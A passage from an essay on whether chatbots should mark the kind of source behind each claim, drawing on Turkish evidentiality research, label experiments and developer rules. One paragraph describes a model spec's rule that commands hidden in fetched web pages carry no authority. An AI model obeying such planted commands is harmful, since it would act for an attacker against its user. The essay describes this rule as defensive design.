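> Personal experience: A bar of soap in the bed may prevent cramp.
>
> Scripture: People who do physical work sleep well, whether they eat little or much.
>
> Fiction: Breathing the scent of a large field of poppies sends people to sleep.

| Form | Words | Main strength | Main weakness |
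|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 51 | Brevity | All four claims look alike |
| Attributing phrases | 77 | The mark stays with the sentence when someone copies it | Tedious in a long answer |
| Source labels | 56 | Readers can scan them quickly | No room for the poster's doubts |
| Quotation | 76 | Keeps the source's hedges, jokes and style | Doesn't identify the source |
| Separate blocks | 57 | One mark can cover many claims | Splits up evidence on the same point |

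Quotation is the riskiest form for fiction, though it looks like the most faithful. Baum's sentence about the poppies begins "Now it is well known that", so a quotation that included those words would sound more authoritative than the paraphrase. Quotations need the source named beside them, and in that form they suit scripture especially well, because its exact wording matters and the reader can look up the verse.

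Labels and blocks don't work well for sources that report other sources, as with the story of James Bartley and the whale. An attributing phrase can name both sources, as in "an encyclopedia traces the story to an unsigned newspaper item". Attributing phrases are probably the best default for ordinary prose, and labels are better for lists and tables, where a repeated phrase would be hard to read.

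### Languages that make speakers mark their sources

In about a quarter of the world's languages, speakers have to indicate how they know what they are saying. Linguists call this *evidentiality*, and Alexandra Aikhenvald's *Evidentiality* (2004) surveys it across many languages. In Tariana, a language of north-west Amazonia, someone who reports that José played football has to choose among five verb endings, depending on whether she saw him play, heard him play, inferred it from traces, assumed it from what she knows of him, or learned it from somebody else.

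In Turkish, the form of a past-tense verb shows how the speaker knows about the event. *Evidentials and cognition*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of *Ali geldi* and *Ali gelmiş*. Both mean that Ali came, but a speaker uses the first if she has direct evidence and the second if she heard about it or worked it out. English speakers can add "apparently" or "I heard that", but English grammar doesn't require them to.

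The Turkish ending *-miş* also marks some genres. *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?* (Tosun, Vaid and Geraci, 2013) lists its uses as inference, hearsay, surprise, and the telling of jokes, myths, folktales and dreams. Turkish folktales traditionally open with *Bir varmış, bir yokmuş* ("once there was, once there wasn't"), which uses the ending twice. A Turkish speaker retelling the song about Jack and the whale can therefore mark each sentence as a story by adding one syllable. But the speaker could use the same ending to relay a neighbour's account of a car crash, so it doesn't distinguish hearsay from fiction.

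This precedent shows that people can mark their sources constantly without finding it a burden. The argument for marking would be stronger if it also helped people remember where their information came from, which Tosun and colleagues tested. They recruited 26 people who spoke only Turkish, 29 who spoke Turkish and English, and 21 who spoke only English. Everyone read 30 sentences in their own language, supposedly as a comprehension test. Half were in the first-hand form ("Mary missed her flight"), and the other half had the *-miş* ending in Turkish or a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly" in English. Five minutes later, participants took a surprise test in which they had to say whether they had seen each sentence and in which form.

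The table converts the published scores into the share of recognised sentences that people remembered as first-hand. Someone with a perfect memory would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| Group | Sentences that were first-hand | Sentences that were second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 62% | 34% |
| Turkish only | 65% | 58% |
| Turkish and English | 67% | 60% |

Tosun and colleagues conclude that obligatory marking gives first-hand information a privileged place in memory, but their figures support a less flattering interpretation. The Turkish speakers remembered most sentences as first-hand whether they were or not. The share they remembered as first-hand differed by only about 7 points between first-hand and non-first-hand sentences, compared with 28 points for the English speakers.

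The comparison was not quite fair to the Turkish speakers. Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, point out that English speakers only had to remember whether a sentence had included an extra word, while Turkish speakers had to remember which of two endings a verb had. Ünal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing memory for events instead of sentences. People saw either an event or only its aftermath, from which they could infer what had happened. Later they often believed they had seen events they had only inferred, and Turkish and English speakers made this mistake equally often.

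Studies of children are no more encouraging. In one comparison, Turkish-speaking four-year-olds remembered the sources of new facts 40.3% of the time and English-speaking four-year-olds 24.1%. However, the figures come from separate studies, and Tosun and Vaid note that the difference had disappeared by age six. A study of children who speak Korean, which also has evidential markers, found no advantage over English speakers at age three or five.

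Evidential marking may still affect how much people remember. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?* describes an experiment by Aydın and Fitneva in which Turkish adults recalled more sentences with the first-hand ending than with the hearsay ending *-miş*. Forgetting hearsay sooner than eyewitness reports could be sensible, but it doesn't help a reader who remembers a claim and forgets that it was hearsay.

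The English speakers' results are more relevant to chatbots because "reportedly" is an attributing phrase, though a very vague one. After five minutes, people misremembered about a third of the sentences containing such a word as plain statements of fact. "A kitchen fitter thinks" may be more memorable than "reportedly", but these studies didn't test that. Attributing phrases probably matter most during reading, when someone decides whether to believe a claim or act on it.

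### What labels do to readers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combines eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American AI users and an experiment with 5,151 more. Each person in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, such as the advice to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

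The screenshots also differed in what appeared with the answer. Some people saw a row of source icons, and others saw the chatbot's confidence shown as a label, a percentage or a speech bubble. Another group saw source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree", and a control group saw only the answer.

People who saw only source icons rated the answer's accuracy 3.79 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.66 for those who saw a percentage and 3.66 for those who saw a bubble. These differences could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Source icons led to significantly more trust than percentages did, but not significantly more than any other design or no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust.

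That last result is less of a problem for labels than it seems, because someone who has just learned that the plant advice is wrong no longer needs a hint about its reliability. Users of real chatbots rarely get such a correction, so the label's effect before a correction is what matters to them.

That effect was small, but the experiment was unlikely to find a benefit. The same icons appeared beside right and wrong answers, so they couldn't help readers tell which was which. They also didn't name a kind of source. Warren and colleagues' results are good evidence that a row of icons does little by itself, but they don't show whether "a forum user thinks" would help. Participants did have room to improve at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they rated the right answers 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63.

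Labels can also do harm. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. In one, the commenter argued that people in Nepal should go on fearing snakes because the tradition had saved many lives. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
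|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Ratings of the sound comments hardly varied with the label and averaged 3.84. Participants who saw no label therefore rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, but the gap was only about 0.5 points among those who saw either "human" label. People had written all of the comments with help from AI, so "human with AI assistance" was the correct label, but it narrowed the gap as much as the false label "human" did.

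This result is strange, because people who saw no label presumably assumed that a person had written the comments. Nahar and colleagues suggest that the label reassured readers and made them less careful. As evidence, they report that participants with the two "human" labels spent about 25 minutes on the study, compared with about 28 for the others. I would be cautious about the size of the effect until somebody repeats the experiment.

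The labels also named the author. Who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is logical, but the genre of a claim is often relevant to whether to believe it. Still, the label "encyclopedia" could plausibly make readers less vigilant, as "human" did.

Marking some claims can change how much people believe the unmarked ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. People believed the headlines with warnings less. But they believed the unmarked false headlines more than a control group that saw no warnings did, apparently because they assumed someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. The effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

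### Objections to marking

The most practical objection is that attributing phrases clutter answers. They added 26 words to the answer about sleep, or about six seconds of reading at 240 words a minute. With the same number of added words per claim, an answer with 20 claims would grow by 130 words. Developers are trying to shorten answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update in March that reduced unnecessary caveats and other phrasing that "can interrupt the flow of conversation". Readers may also stop noticing a mark that appears in every sentence, as they stop noticing the standard warning that a chatbot can make mistakes. The Turkish speakers' poor memory for verb endings is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it.

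Both problems shrink if the model marks the kind of source only for claims that need it. Readers are also probably less likely to skip a phrase that changes with the source, such as "a kitchen fitter on a forum thinks", than a badge that always looks the same.

A model may also misidentify the kind of source, especially if it is a rare kind such as fiction. Describing the source instead of classifying it can limit the damage. If the model's answer includes "a page on the SCP Foundation's website, where volunteers write horror stories," the reader can check that description and correct the model if it is wrong.

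Answers from training alone are harder to label by source, because the model has no record of where it learned a claim. Requiring a source every time would encourage it to invent some. The model can still describe the claim's standing, as in "a popular home remedy", or say that it can't identify the source.

People disagree about how to classify some sources, so whoever writes the labels has to take a side. In 2023 Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "state-affiliated media", a term it had used for outlets such as Russia's RT, and NPR soon left the site. The label "scripture" is awkward for the Book of Tobit, which only some Bibles include. Calling Wikipedia an encyclopedia is correct, but some readers would want to know that volunteers write it.

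Names and plain facts usually avoid these disputes. "In the Book of Tobit" is neutral, and "according to Wikipedia" lets readers apply their own opinion of Wikipedia. For a broadcaster, a model can report who funds it and who appoints its managers, if that matters to the claim. Somebody still has to decide when a broadcaster's funding is worth mentioning, but this approach is easier to defend than a single label that covers both NPR and RT.

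Readers might also treat the label as a verdict and stop thinking about the evidence, as Nahar and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Search engines already use labels such as "Highly Cited" and "From a known medical source". *From Tool to Teacher* (Elsweiler, 2026) classes these as *nudges*, design features that steer people's choices without explaining anything. The labels rarely come with an explanation of what they mean or who awarded them, so readers don't learn to judge sources for themselves. Websites would also have an incentive to imitate whichever kind of source gets the best label.

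An attributing phrase can reduce this risk by describing the evidence. "One man had no cramp for a few nights after putting soap in his bed, but he had also started drinking more water" is longer than "forum post", but it lets a reader judge how strong the evidence is. Participants in Warren and colleagues' interviews liked excerpts for a similar reason. One said of a design with quotations that "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source". All eight participants were under 30, so their preferences may not be typical.

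Naming the kind of source is still useful when a well-calibrated assistant states its confidence, because readers may misunderstand what the stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how to read a percentage. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. "A forum user thinks" is less precise than "85%", but there are fewer ways to misread it.

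If a model has checked a forum user's claim against good evidence, it can cite that evidence and leave the forum out. Better models should therefore need to label source types less often.

### Marking only when it would change the reading

A model can apply the rule by asking how the reader would react if she later learned what kind of source a claim came from. If she would reasonably believe the claim less, understand it differently or act differently, it needs a mark. In the answer about sleep, the three sentences other than the advice on bedtimes need marks, because readers would take them differently if they knew about the kitchen fitter, Ecclesiastes or Oz.

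This saves only four words in the example, which has unusually many odd sources. In a typical answer, such as one about how to repot a houseplant, nearly every claim might need no source label.

Whether a model needs to say that it is relaying fiction depends on the reader. An SCP fan and a child who has never heard of the site might type the same question, but only the child needs the words "in the story". When the model can't tell who is asking, including the phrase is safer, because it would only mildly bore the fan, while omitting it could badly mislead the child.

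Selective marking also brings back the problem that Pennycook and colleagues found, because readers may assume that unmarked claims have been checked. The invented chatbot described earlier takes half its claims from an encyclopedia (95% true), 30% from a forum (70% true) and 20% from fiction (50% true). If it marks four in five of the forum and fiction claims, the unmarked claims are 89.5% true, but a reader who assumes that they all come from the encyclopedia will think they are 95% true.

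Whether this hurts her depends on the stakes. If a mistake loses three times what a correct answer gains, she averages 0.35 per question by acting on the unmarked claims, compared with 0.14 if there were no marks. If a mistake loses ten times as much, acting is worthwhile only when a claim is more than 90.9% likely to be correct. She will act when she shouldn't and lose about 0.09 per question, whereas without marks she would have acted on none of the claims and lost nothing.

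Incomplete marking is therefore most dangerous on the topics where people most want guidance. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, against 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. They suggest showing fuller evidence for high-stakes questions and less for everyday use. The same approach would suit marks that show the kind of source. A medical answer could mark every claim, including those from good sources, so that readers wouldn't infer anything from a missing mark, while an answer about houseplants could mark only the exceptions.

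### What developers' rules and the law ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, already relies on provenance to decide whose instructions a model should follow. Every message has a role that records where it came from, such as the developer, the user or a tool. Text fetched from a web page has no authority by default, so the model shouldn't treat a command hidden in the page as an instruction. A model that can track who gave an instruction should, with suitable training, also be able to track who made a claim.

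The document is more general about what users should learn. It says that models can reduce the harm from their errors partly by giving people "the information they need to make their own informed decisions". The kind of source is sometimes part of that information. The document also has rules called *guidelines*, which context can override. For example, the model may swear if a user asks for a realistic pirate. A rule about marking the kind of source would fit well as a guideline, because users would get the marks by default, but fans could still have a conversation inside a story without constant reminders.

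OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change matters for questions such as "How did James Bartley survive inside the whale?", which assume the story is true. A model would struggle to correct that assumption without explaining where the story came from.

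A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. For instance, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't count as endorsing it. In a conversation about the Book of Jonah, Claude could describe the three days in the fish without repeating "in the Book of Jonah". The framework is much less clear in an answer that puts Jonah next to Michael Packard, the lobster diver.

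Since 2022, Google has labelled some news results "Highly Cited" to point readers to stories that other news organisations often link to. The label indicates a story's standing among journalists but not what kind of story it is, and a widely cited story can still be wrong.

The law has so far focused on disclosing the use of AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Neither duty requires a chatbot to say what kind of source it is relaying, such as when its advice about poppies comes from a children's novel, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.
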